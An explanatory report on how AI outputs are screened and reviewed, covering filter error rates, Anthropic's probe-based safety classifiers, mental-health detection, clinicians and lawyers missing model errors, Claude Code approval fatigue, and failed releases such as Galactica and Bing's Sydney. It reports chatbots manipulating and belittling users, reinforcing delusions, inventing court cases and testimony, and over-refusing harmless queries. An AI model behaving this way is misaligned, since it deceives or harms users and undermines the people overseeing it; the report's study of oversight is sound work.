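ChatGPT's consumer plans handled about 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025. Assuming each reply has 200 words, that makes about 525 billion words a day. Reading them at the same 250 words a minute would take 35 million hours, or nearly 4.4 million eight-hour shifts, every day. This is more than a hundred times the figure for 2021.

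Today's total is probably higher. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). By November it had 1.2 billion users, according to OpenAI's Adam Fry, as reported in Schwartz (2026), *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume*. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) also reports that users send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than they did at the start.

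Even with unlimited staff, a reviewer would need 48 seconds to read a 200-word reply and longer to check whether it was right, and many users would not wait. The reviewer would also need to know enough about insulin, tax law or whatever the user asked about. So companies that want human review usually have a filter select a small part of the traffic for people to read, and how well this works depends on the filter's accuracy.

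### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose users send a billion messages and 1 in 10,000 is harmful. A filter catches 99% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. These numbers are illustrative, but the filter's rates would be good for a classifier.

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 99,000 | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Harmless | 999,900 | 998,900,100 | 999,900,000 |
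| Total | 1,098,900 | 998,901,100 | 1,000,000,000 |

The filter misses 1,000 harmful messages, and only 99,000 of its 1,098,900 flags are correct, or about 9%. In general, if *p* is the share of messages that are harmful, *c* the share of those that the filter catches, and *f* the share of harmless messages that it flags by mistake, then the share of flags that are correct is

*pc* / (*pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

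Here the share of flagged messages that are actually harmful is 0.000099 / (0.000099 + 0.0009999), or about 0.09. Harmless messages outnumber harmful ones by 9,999 to 1, so even a 0.1% error rate among them produces more false flags than there are harmful messages.

The consequences depend on what the company does with a flagged message. If it blocks the message, nearly a million harmless requests fail. If a person spends a minute reviewing each flag, the reviews take about 2,300 eight-hour shifts, most of them spent on harmless conversations. If the company only adds a helpline number, false alarms do little harm, so it can set a low threshold for flagging.

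Suppose the company raises the threshold so that the filter wrongly flags only 0.01% of harmless messages. If the filter still caught 99% of the harmful ones, about half its flags would now be correct. But a higher threshold normally lets more harmful messages through. If the catch rate fell to 90%, the filter would miss 10,000 of them, ten times as many as before. Until the company builds a better filter, it can reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other.

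### What one company's filters cost

Anthropic has published more about its filters than most companies have. It tested an early version of its weapons filter on 5,000 randomly chosen conversations from Claude.ai, its consumer chatbot. The filter raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refused conversations, and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model, according to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). The extra cost was a serious drawback for a service with millions of users.

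Cunningham and colleagues describe a redesign in which a check that needs very little computation runs on every exchange, and one that needs more runs only on exchanges that look suspicious. The first check is a linear probe, a weighted sum of numbers that the model already calculates as it writes. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, they estimate that the probe takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier. When the probe's score is high enough, a separate classifier also scores the exchange, and the software combines the two scores.

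Cunningham and colleagues compared this system with three earlier designs:

| Design | Computing cost compared with previous generation | Share of real queries refused |
|---|---|---|
| Previous generation: separate filters for input and output | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small classifier first, larger one if needed | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe first, classifier if needed | 3.5% | 0.050% |

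The figures for the final design come from a month-long shadow run on Claude Sonnet 4.5's real traffic, starting on 1 December 2025. In a shadow run, a filter scores live messages without affecting what users see. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the second classifier. For every billion queries, the design would run about 55 million second checks and refuse 500,000 queries.

These are good results, especially on cost. If the 23.7% measured for the early version is a fair baseline, the new filter adds less than 1% to the cost of running the model. The fall in refusals is less impressive than Anthropic's comparison of 0.05% with the original 0.38% suggests, because the previous-generation design refused only 0.073% when Anthropic's engineers retested it with a new threshold. Much of the improvement may therefore come from the choice of threshold, or from counting queries where the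 earlier study counted conversations.

A refusal rate of 0.05% also means that the filter wrongly blocked at most one query in 2,000, half the rate in the illustration above. But the refusal rate doesn't measure how many dangerous answers got through, since a filter that never flagged anything would have a refusal rate of zero and miss every dangerous answer. To count the misses in real traffic, someone would have to read a large sample of the answers the filter passed.

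The filter's task is also fairly narrow. Detailed instructions for making a nerve agent are dangerous whoever asks for them. Most harmful advice harms only particular people and often looks just like good advice, so a filter for bad medical answers would probably not work as well.

### Counting users in distress

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated from its records of real conversations that 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users have conversations that include explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. It estimated that 0.07% show possible signs of an emergency involving psychosis or mania, and the two groups overlap. If those shares still held for 1.2 billion weekly users, they would come to about 1.8 million and 840,000 people every week.

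To make the estimates, OpenAI defined the warning signs, had outside mental health experts review the definitions, and used an automated system to look for the signs in current traffic. It also estimated that 0.05% of messages contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, and 0.01% contained possible signs of psychosis or mania. It warned that its estimates could change materially as its methods improved, because small differences in measurement greatly affect estimates of rare events.

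OpenAI acknowledged that it had to accept some false positives to find a useful share of unsafe conversations, and compared this to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. A detector that wrongly flagged one harmless message in 10,000 would produce OpenAI's 0.01% figure for psychosis and mania even if no user had either condition. The company's announcement did not include the detector's error rates, so outsiders cannot tell how far off the estimate might be, or whether it is too high or too low. The detector also works only from text, so it will miss people who hide what they are going through.

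The measured share of ChatGPT use that concerns mental health depends almost entirely on the definition used, according to epocrates' summary of a study of 620,699 public conversations. Under a conservative definition, which required an identifiable real person seeking help for a psychological problem, the share was 0.21%. The study measured much more than emergencies, and people who make their conversations public may not be typical users.

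The estimates are still useful. Even if OpenAI's figure for suicidal planning were ten times too high, the true number would be 180,000 people a week with today's number of users, far too many for a small team to help individually. The newsletter Platformer welcomed the figures and hoped that OpenAI would publish new ones within six months or a year, to show whether changes to the model had made the harms less common. OpenAI's update in February 2026 gave a new total for weekly users and described work on parental controls and trusted contacts. In September the company published a new test of how models reply in mental health conversations, described in *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). The public could not learn how many users are in crisis from better safeguards or test scores alone.

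### What a test before release can establish

Because the conversations that matter are rare and hard to find, OpenAI also tests its models before release. A model replies to prepared conversations, and experts or automated graders score the replies. The conversations are deliberately difficult. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* explains that the company built new ones around cases its existing models did not yet handle well, so the error rates do not represent average traffic.

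The October 2025 update to GPT-5 shows how much the choice of measurement matters. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about psychosis, mania and similar problems, automated graders found that 92% of the new version's replies met OpenAI's standard, up from 27% for the August version. Failures therefore fell by about 89%. OpenAI estimated that failures in challenging conversations of this type fell by 65% in real traffic. Clinicians who compared the new version with an older model, GPT-4o, found 39% fewer undesired replies. All three results showed improvement, but a company with only the automated grades would have overestimated it.

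Independent testers face similar limits. Transluce simulated more than 50,000 conversations between 77 model versions and 157 invented users, many of them difficult edge cases, and used automated judges to score 14 kinds of behaviour. Over 30 clinical experts helped define the behaviours, and OpenAI and Anthropic provided anonymised data on real use to make the conversations more realistic. Simulation puts no vulnerable person at risk and lets testers give every model the same user. But an invented user cannot come to harm, so the results only show how a model replies, and testers have to infer the effect on people.

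Even a perfect test score leaves room for many failures. If a model handles all of 1,000 randomly chosen conversations correctly, its true failure rate could still be about 0.3%, because a model with that rate would have about a 5% chance of passing all 1,000 (0.997 to the power of 1,000). To be equally confident that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, testers would need about 30,000 conversations without a failure. These figures assume that the test conversations resemble real ones, which they may not.

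A test result helps the company decide whether to release the model, train it further, or restrict its uses, but it cannot correct any single answer. OpenAI's estimate that 0.05% of messages show signs of suicidal thoughts would imply 1.3 million such messages a day at the June 2025 traffic of 2.6 billion daily messages. If a model replied badly to 1% of them, a rate chosen only for illustration, it would give 13,000 bad replies a day. The company would know roughly how many bad replies to expect, but not who would get them.

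### Who chooses the error rate

The developer makes most of this choice. OpenAI wrote the standard for a good reply, chose the test conversations, and decided that 92% on the hard ones was good enough to release while it kept working on the rest. More than 170 clinicians helped by writing ideal replies, rating the model's replies or giving advice. Those who rated replies agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. When experts disagree this often, someone at the company has to decide which replies count as failures.

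Anthropic made a similar decision when it set the thresholds for its filters. For several versions, its engineers chose the threshold at which the filter would refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chats, and then measured how much protection it gave. With refusals fixed this way, a weaker filter misses more dangerous answers. The engineers could instead have fixed the share of dangerous answers to catch, in which case a weaker filter would refuse more harmless questions.

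Companies have a commercial reason to care more about refusals than about bad advice. A student whose chemistry question is blocked notices at once and may switch to a competitor, but bad advice often goes unnoticed. Lawsuits and news coverage give companies a reason to prevent harmful outputs, but they work best for harms that people can see and trace to a chatbot, such as the suicide of a user who left a long record of messages with it.

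An operator that builds on someone else's model has less choice than the model's developer. A pharmacy, for example, can ban topics, add its own filter or stop its chatbot from discussing medicine altogether. But it cannot retrain a model it only rents, so if it lets the chatbot answer questions about doses, it takes on whatever error rate the developer considered acceptable.

Outside testers can put pressure on developers, though usually after the public has begun using the model. A developer can also withdraw a release, as OpenAI did with an update to GPT-4o in April 2025. Transluce's results suggest that companies have no common standard for what to release. The newest models in its study reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of simulated conversations, depending on the model. Even the worst of these did much better than GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5, which did so in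 69% to 82%.

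## How well do professionals and the public catch a model's errors?

Someone who reviews a model's answer before anyone relies on it can stop a mistake only if they notice it. In experiments, doctors often miss mistakes, although some kinds of review work much better than others. Members of the public have a harder job because they may not give the model all the relevant facts, and they often can't tell which of its suggestions are right.

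### Why reviewers accept wrong answers

Automation bias was a known problem in aviation, medicine and the military long before chatbots. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed studies from all three fields in 2010 and explained the bias in terms of attention. Checking a system's output takes attention, and people are especially likely to skip it when they have a lot else to think about.

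A reviewer who has seen hundreds of good drafts has little reason to expect the next one to be bad, so a more accurate model may get less careful review. Suppose a hospital's model makes errors in 100 of every 1,000 drafts and the reviewer misses a third of them, so about 33 get through. A better model makes errors in only 10, but the reviewer has relaxed and misses two thirds, so about 7 get through. Patients are safer with the better model, but the reviewer now reads the same number of drafts to catch about 3 errors instead of 67, and the hospital would be mistaken to still consider the reviewer its main safeguard.

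### Doctors checking drafted replies

Biro and colleagues (2025) measured how often doctors miss errors in AI-drafted replies. They asked 20 primary care doctors around Baltimore and Washington to review and edit 18 drafts, four of which contained significant errors (Medical Economics, *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*). One draft had a typo in a drug's name, and another gave outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccines. A third overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth attributed a child's symptoms to a stomach bug when the child had diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening condition caused by a lack of insulin.

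In the PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 doctors reviewed AI-generated drafts, four of which contained errors. The average doctor missed two thirds of the faulty drafts, and one doctor caught all four. At least 13 doctors missed each error, and only five flagged the error involving ketoacidosis. Afterwards, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use.

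In this experiment, doctors sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts without any edits. Since at least 65% of doctors missed each error, a fair number must have edited a draft and still left the error in. The heavy editing researchers have seen in live pilots is therefore weak evidence that doctors there are catching mistakes.

The study included only twenty doctors, and none of them was replying to a real patient. A tired doctor can miss ketoacidosis without using a model, but the study can't show how many of these doctors would have missed it when writing the reply themselves, because they all worked from a model's drafts.

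Clinicians seem to ignore most AI-drafted replies to patients. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined the records of 75 health professionals at a large New York health system and found that they used 19.4% of drafts. The software wrote a draft for every message, including the 80% that got no reply, which gave staff more to read. Such low use suggests that clinicians don't trust the drafts blindly, but it doesn't show that they catch the errors in the drafts they keep. They may discard a draft because it is long-winded, and *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that drafts were generally longer than what clinicians write.

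The same review found inconsistent time savings, although many clinicians felt less burdened. Correcting an AI's mistakes can even slow doctors down, according to Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), which describes an analysis of 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care doctors. If careful checking uses up the time a hospital bought the software to save, managers will be tempted to settle for less checking.

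### When review helps

Doctors do much better in some settings. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested 46 dermatology doctors from 21 countries with CORA, an assistant that answers medical questions and cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports. Each doctor answered a multiple-choice question alone, then saw CORA's answer and sources and could change their own answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Over 736 decisions, the doctors corrected 110 wrong answers and gave up 23 right ones.

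The sources strongly influenced whether doctors accepted CORA's answer. In 48 decisions, the doctor began with the right answer and CORA gave a wrong one. Doctors kept their right answer in 23 of the 25 cases where none of CORA's sources seemed to support its answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where at least one did. These are small numbers, and the doctors judged the sources for themselves, so the questions with convincing but wrong sources may simply have been harder. Still, a company that adds links to its chatbot's answers shouldn't assume that users will catch the errors, because a link that looks relevant can make a wrong answer more persuasive.

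Chanda and colleagues' counts also imply that CORA itself was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%. The doctors improved a great deal with its help, but would have scored higher still by accepting all its suggestions.

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, mostly before ChatGPT could have influenced them. They measured differences in standard deviations (Hedges' *g*), which reflect how widely scores vary. People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.23.

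The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. When people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46. When the AI outperformed people, the combination fell short of the AI by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from a study by Cabrera and colleagues, who used the same design for both:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
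| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

People who are good at a task may also be good at deciding when to overrule the AI. Someone who can't recognise a fake review, for example, might not notice when the AI has misjudged one. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its reasoning made no significant difference on average.

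In 2024, Goh and colleagues found that access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, according to *AI Consilium* (2026). In a 2025 trial by Goh and colleagues, doctors with GPT-4 gave better answers about how to treat patients but took longer. Everett and colleagues (2026) tested two arrangements, with the AI's opinion coming before or after the doctor's. Both improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, but doctors working with the AI did not clearly do better than the AI alone.

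This evidence is not enough to justify removing the doctor, even if models keep improving, because most such experiments use written cases that give the doctor and the model much the same facts. The model may have more information about insulin than the child's clinician, but only she can phone the parent and ask about the last injection. Review is most valuable where the reviewer has information that the model lacks and enough time to use it.

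### When a reviewer makes a bad system look acceptable

Many governments require human oversight as a condition of using algorithms. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 policy documents, 23 of them laws or bills. The paper covers decisions such as whether a judge should follow a risk score and keep a defendant in jail before trial. Green looked for evidence that people can provide the oversight these policies expect, and the vast majority of the research suggested that they can't do so reliably.

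Green also argues that human review can let an agency adopt a doubtful algorithm without fixing it. The agency can point to the official who makes the final decision, and critics who might have stopped the project accept it. If the algorithm then causes harm, the agency and the vendor can blame the official, who had little chance of catching the error. On this view, a useless reviewer is worse than none, because without one the agency would have had to defend the algorithm itself.

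He would keep human oversight, but he proposes that an agency explain in writing why an algorithm is suitable for the decision at all and give evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then review this justification, and the agency could not use the algorithm without approval.

The newer medical evidence is more favorable to reviewers than Green's assessment was. The doctors in Chanda's study corrected nearly five times as many answers as they changed from right to wrong. Green's proposal to test reviewers before relying on them still applies even if reviewers are useful. A hospital could do this fairly cheaply by planting a few errors in drafts, counting how many its clinicians catch, and intercepting the rest before they reach patients.

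OpenAI's terms are open to a similar objection. They require ChatGPT users to evaluate outputs themselves, which makes the parent at home the reviewer without any evidence that the parent can do it.

### Invented citations in court

Language models sometimes invent court decisions, and lawyers ought to be good at catching these errors. A lawyer can usually look up whether a decision exists. The lawyer who signs a filing is personally responsible for it, and opposing lawyers have a strong reason to check it.

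In *Mata v. Avianca*, the best-known case, lawyers suing an airline in New York filed a document citing at least six decisions that ChatGPT had made up. When the court questioned the decisions, the lawyers stood by them and submitted what they said were copies, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023 the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 (Charlotin, *AI Hallucination Cases*). The programmer Simon Willison hoped at the time that the publicity would keep other lawyers from making the same mistake. Two years later, he called that assumption naive (Willison, 2025).

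Damien Charlotin's database lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. It has grown quickly:

| Date | Cases listed | New cases per day since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June 2025 | 149 | |
| 16 December 2025 | 690 | 2.8 |
| 17 May 2026 | 1,455 | 5.0 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | 5.0 |

The two 2025 counts come from eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). The latest count comes from Vaquill AI, which also reports that 1,492 of the cases were in the United States. The daily rates are simple averages of the cases added, which may include older cases that Charlotin found late.

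These figures don't measure how careful lawyers are. The database includes people who represent themselves, and it omits invented citations that no court noticed. No one knows how many filings lawyers now write with AI. If that number has grown faster than the number of recorded cases, lawyers may be checking better than they did in 2023, though penalties have not stopped invented citations from reaching courts.

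Training hasn't stopped professionals from missing a model's errors either. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who chaired the AI subcommittee at a firm with an AI policy and more than 200 trained employees. When he learned that his filing contained invented quotations, he deleted the quotation marks but kept his wrong description of what the courts had decided. The court ordered him to pay $2,500. The cases were real, so someone had to read them to find the errors, because looking up their names would have revealed nothing wrong.

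Models can invent facts as well as law. New Mexico's highest court fined a lawyer after ChatGPT made up police testimony in a murder appeal, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*. Software made for lawyers reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. Magesh and colleagues found in 2025 that legal research tools that look up real documents still hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026).

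In court, other readers may catch errors that the signing lawyer missed. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a New York federal judge imposed case-ending sanctions over false AI citations and ordered the lawyer responsible to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered them. But a parent who gets bad advice about insulin has no opponent with a reason to look for the mistake.

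### When the public uses a model

Members of the public usually have neither a professional's knowledge nor a second reader. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested how well the public can assess health problems with a model's help in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common health problems and agreed on the right response to each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions a sensible person should consider.

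The researchers then recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups each talked to one model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group used whatever they would use at home, usually a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Participants handled up to two scenarios each, which gave 600 answers per group. For each scenario, they chose one of the five responses and listed the conditions that had influenced their choice. The list counted as correct if it included at least one condition from the doctors' list.

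When given the full scenario, the models on average named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right response 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right response less than 44.2% of the time. The control group, which worked without the models, did just as well at choosing a response and had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition.

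Part of the loss happened before the model gave any advice:

| Model | Named a relevant condition when it had the full scenario | Named one while talking to a participant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the participant left important information out of the first message, like the parent who doesn't mention the last injection. The participant mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those 16 conversations. Some participants asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, and got narrow answers.

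A patient doesn't need to know which symptoms matter if the doctor knows what to ask when taking a history. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) describes a 1975 study of 80 new outpatients. In 66 cases, the diagnosis doctors reached from the referral letter and the history matched the one they finally accepted.

The rest of the loss came after the model had given good advice. The models mentioned a relevant condition in at least roughly two thirds of conversations, but participants included one in at most about a third of their final answers. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were correct. Of the conditions participants listed in their final answers, 38.7% were correct, so they chose among the suggestions only slightly better than chance.

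The models also made mistakes that a layperson could hardly have caught. Two participants described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words. The model correctly told one to seek emergency care but told the other to lie down in a dark room. Neither participant could see the other's answer, and the bad advice would have sounded reasonable to someone who thought they had a migraine. Other participants did steer the model away from its mistakes.

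The study also casts doubt on some of the tests that companies use before release. Models sometimes scored above 80% on medical exam questions about a condition while participants who used them scored below 20% on the matching scenario. When Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with patients simulated by a model, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did. Their results also did not predict which scenarios real people would find hard. Transluce's simulated conversations about mental health test the model's behaviour instead, but they also depend on how closely the simulated users resemble real ones.

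The participants weren't ill, and they earned only £2.25 each. Someone with chest pain would probably try harder, though they might also be too frightened to think clearly. The larger doubt is whether the results apply to newer models, since the study used ones available in the autumn of 2024. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical tests. But more medical knowledge would have changed little, since the models already named a relevant condition almost every time they had the full scenario. Any improvement would depend more on whether newer models prompt users for missing facts and make the most important suggestion clear.

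The evidence is mixed. Healey and colleagues found that models tested in 2026 still often recommended insulin without an adequate warning about earlier doses. Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT Health, a version of ChatGPT for medical questions. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* reports that ChatGPT Health recommended waiting 24 to 48 hours to see a doctor in more than half of the cases that called for an emergency department. In borderline cases, its advice often became less urgent when family or friends played down the symptoms.

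Users with some training can benefit a great deal from a model. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a 2026 trial of 68 students, found that those with a model chose the right diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without. In a case of a rare disease that inflames the blood vessels, 85.3% of the students with a model got the diagnosis right and none of the others did. Medical students probably know enough to describe a case properly and recognise a good suggestion.

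Bean's percentages are therefore probably too low for people using today's best chatbots. But the gap between how a model performs alone and how it performs with a user may not have closed, and a company can find out only by testing its chatbot on real people.

### Do warnings help?

Chatbot users may need to be warned that answers can be wrong. Researchers at the MIT Media Lab showed people answers to medical questions without saying whether a doctor or an AI had written them. People found the AI's answers more thorough and easier to understand, and preferred them even when they were incorrect, according to DHInsights. Clear writing usually suggests that a writer knows the subject, but it is weak evidence that a language model's answer is accurate.

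Even doctors seem to need more than a general awareness of the risk. *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, in NEJM Clinician, describes a trial in which 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. About 70% did. Those whose version contained deliberate errors did significantly worse than those whose version had none. Every doctor had taken the course, so the trial can't show how much worse they would have done without it.

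More specific warnings have worked better. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 doctors trained in using AI assessed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. The researchers told one group how accurate ChatGPT was on a standard test. They also showed this group an accuracy score and a red, amber or green light for each recommendation, based on ratings from three other models. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw only the recommendations, although the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points.

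The trial tested the two cues together, so it can't separate their effects. But the traffic light has an advantage over a standard disclaimer because it directs a busy reader's attention to the answers most likely to be wrong. People soon learn to ignore a disclaimer that appears under every answer, right or wrong. However, if the other models make the same mistake as ChatGPT, the doctor sees a green light beside a wrong answer and has even less reason to check.

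### Approving what an agent does

Personal agents such as OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse can browse the web, send email and buy things. If an agent asks permission before it acts, its user is a human reviewer in the strict sense. The best available figures on how carefully people review such requests come from Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, which used to ask by default before running commands or changing files.

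Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That figure alone doesn't show carelessness, since most of the commands are probably safe. But a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off, and 62% of users have at some point switched them off or told the software not to ask again about a type of command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the underlying problem "approval fatigue".

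To find out whether people were really checking, Anthropic had a research company hire 1,053 testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced one ordinary request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, as one would expect if the testers' attention was wearing out.

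Anthropic's automated check, a classifier that examines each command, blocked 89% of the same commands. The company has a product to promote, and the comparison is somewhat unfair to people. The testers worked in a test environment where a bad command couldn't destroy anything of their own. A classifier can also reach a high catch rate by blocking too much, and the comparison leaves out the safe commands it would have blocked. But these objections don't easily account for a gap as large as the one between 13.6% and 89%.

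In August 2026 Anthropic began making the automated check the default in Claude Code, and in October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. The check now does most of the reviewing that users had been doing badly. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems.

People using Dots or Muse may do better than the testers, because a price or an email recipient's name is easier to understand than a computer command. But a long series of requests will probably tire them too. People seem to review larger requests more carefully. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests. An agent booking a trip might therefore get more careful review by showing the whole itinerary and its cost once, before paying for anything, than by requesting approval for every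 click.

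## What went wrong in consumer releases, and what did the companies do?

Six well-known consumer releases went wrong in public between November 2022 and January 2026, and in most cases someone had foreseen problems. For example, a user in India complained about Microsoft's chatbot months before its launch, and OpenAI's testers had doubts about a ChatGPT update before its release. Nobody was going to review the individual answers, so these warnings were the best chance to prevent the harm.

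### Galactica: disclaimers instead of checks

Meta released Galactica, a language model for science, in mid-November 2022, two weeks before ChatGPT. It published the model and a web demo where anyone could ask for a literature review, an encyclopedia article or a solution to a maths problem.

Galactica's makers knew that it got things wrong. Taylor, Kardas and colleagues (2022) reported in *Galactica* that the largest version scored 26% on TruthfulQA, a test of 817 questions about health, law, finance and other subjects. The other models they compared scored lower. They also wrote that a way to verify a model's output was "critical for production applications". The demo had no way to do this, but it printed a warning with every answer that outputs might be unreliable, according to AI Business' *Meta's Galactica AI Criticized as 'Dangerous' for Science*.

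Within hours, users were posting racist and inaccurate articles that Galactica had written. Gizmodo's *Meta AI Bot Contributed to Fake Research and Nonsense* lists a fake study on the benefits of eating crushed glass and a claim that Black people have no language of their own. Galactica also credited real researchers with papers they had never written. Most of the people posting these examples were testing the demo and weren't fooled. The researchers were at greater risk, because other people might cite the invented papers, and a warning shown to the user doesn't protect the people named in the output.

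Meta took the demo down on 17 November. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, blamed the critics and complained that it was "no longer possible to have some fun by casually misusing it". A year later, Joelle Pineau, Meta's head of AI research, told VentureBeat (2023) that the company had probably misjudged what people would expect of a research project. Meta had also released the demo without a guide to responsible use.

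Galactica's lead author said his team of eight was overstretched and had released a "demo of a base model without checks" (quoted in Willison, 2023). A base model has learned to continue text but has not had the further training that makes a chatbot follow instructions and decline some requests. The team had hoped to learn what scientists would ask, but journalists questioned the model about other subjects, and he thought the team should have known better.

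Taking down the Galactica website ended easy public access, but The Conversation pointed out that people could still get the model. LeCun later said that because of the reaction to Galactica, Meta required researchers to apply for access to its next language model, LLaMA, which soon leaked.

Galactica and ChatGPT both invented facts, and neither Meta nor OpenAI had anyone checking the answers. Unlike Galactica, ChatGPT thrived, perhaps partly because OpenAI had promised less. The biologist Carl Bergstrom objected that Meta had promoted Galactica as a way to get facts, when it worked more like autocomplete. OpenAI presented ChatGPT as a general chatbot and said in the launch announcement that it tended to make things up.

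### Bing chat: a complaint on the support forum

Microsoft launched a chatbot in its search engine, Bing, on 7 February 2023. People had to join a waiting list, but Microsoft planned to admit millions within weeks.

The following week Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the New York Times, talked to Bing's chatbot for two hours. It told him that its real name was Sydney, that it loved him and that he was not happily married. Roose admitted pushing it out of its comfort zone, but said the conversation left him "deeply unsettled" (Mollman, 2023, *Unnerving interactions with ChatGPT and the new Bing*). Other users had hostile conversations too. The people harmed were the users, and as far as anyone knows the harm was mostly distress.

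Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge*, a blog post about the first week, gave two causes for the chatbot's bad replies. Sessions of 15 or more questions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and the model sometimes copied the user's tone. Microsoft said such replies took a lot of prompting to get, so most users would not see them. It also reported that 71% of ratings of the AI's answers were a thumbs up, but that overall figure is little evidence about a failure that appears only in very long conversations.

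Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, told Roose that such things were "impossible to discover in the lab", but Microsoft had already been testing outside the lab. On 23 November 2022 a user in India, Deepa Gupta, had posted on Microsoft's support forum about a Microsoft chatbot called Sydney. Gupta wrote that when he mentioned reporting the chatbot, it replied that nobody would believe him and that he was "irrelevant and doomed". Mollman (2023), in *'You are irrelevant and doomed'*, could not confirm that the replies were authentic, but they closely resemble the ones Roose and others received. Microsoft confirmed that it had been testing a chat feature called Sydney in India since late 2020.

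The problem had apparently come up in a small public trial eleven weeks before the launch. According to Ben Schmidt, an information designer who noticed the post, the Microsoft representative who replied had no idea what was going on. A trial like this is useful only if complaints reach someone who can delay the release.

OpenAI, which supplied the model, warned Microsoft to slow down, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in TheWrap's *Microsoft Ignored OpenAI's Warnings of Fast-Tracking AI Tech Into Bing (Report)*. One of its main worries was that the chatbot would give inaccurate or unhinged replies. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in his defence that after he first saw Sydney, the company built a "safety harness" before launching it (HKCERT).

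The two companies also had a joint Deployment Safety Board to review powerful models before release. Microsoft says the board's process dates from 2021 and that the companies used it for GPT-4, the model behind the new Bing. But Madhyamam reports that a 2026 New Yorker investigation found Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the board's clearance and against OpenAI's advice. Microsoft first denied that the Indian tests used GPT-4, then confirmed that they did. Microsoft's account of the board's role and the New Yorker's finding could both be true if the board reviewed GPT-4 after the tests had begun. Nobody has established whether GPT-4 wrote the replies that Gupta received.

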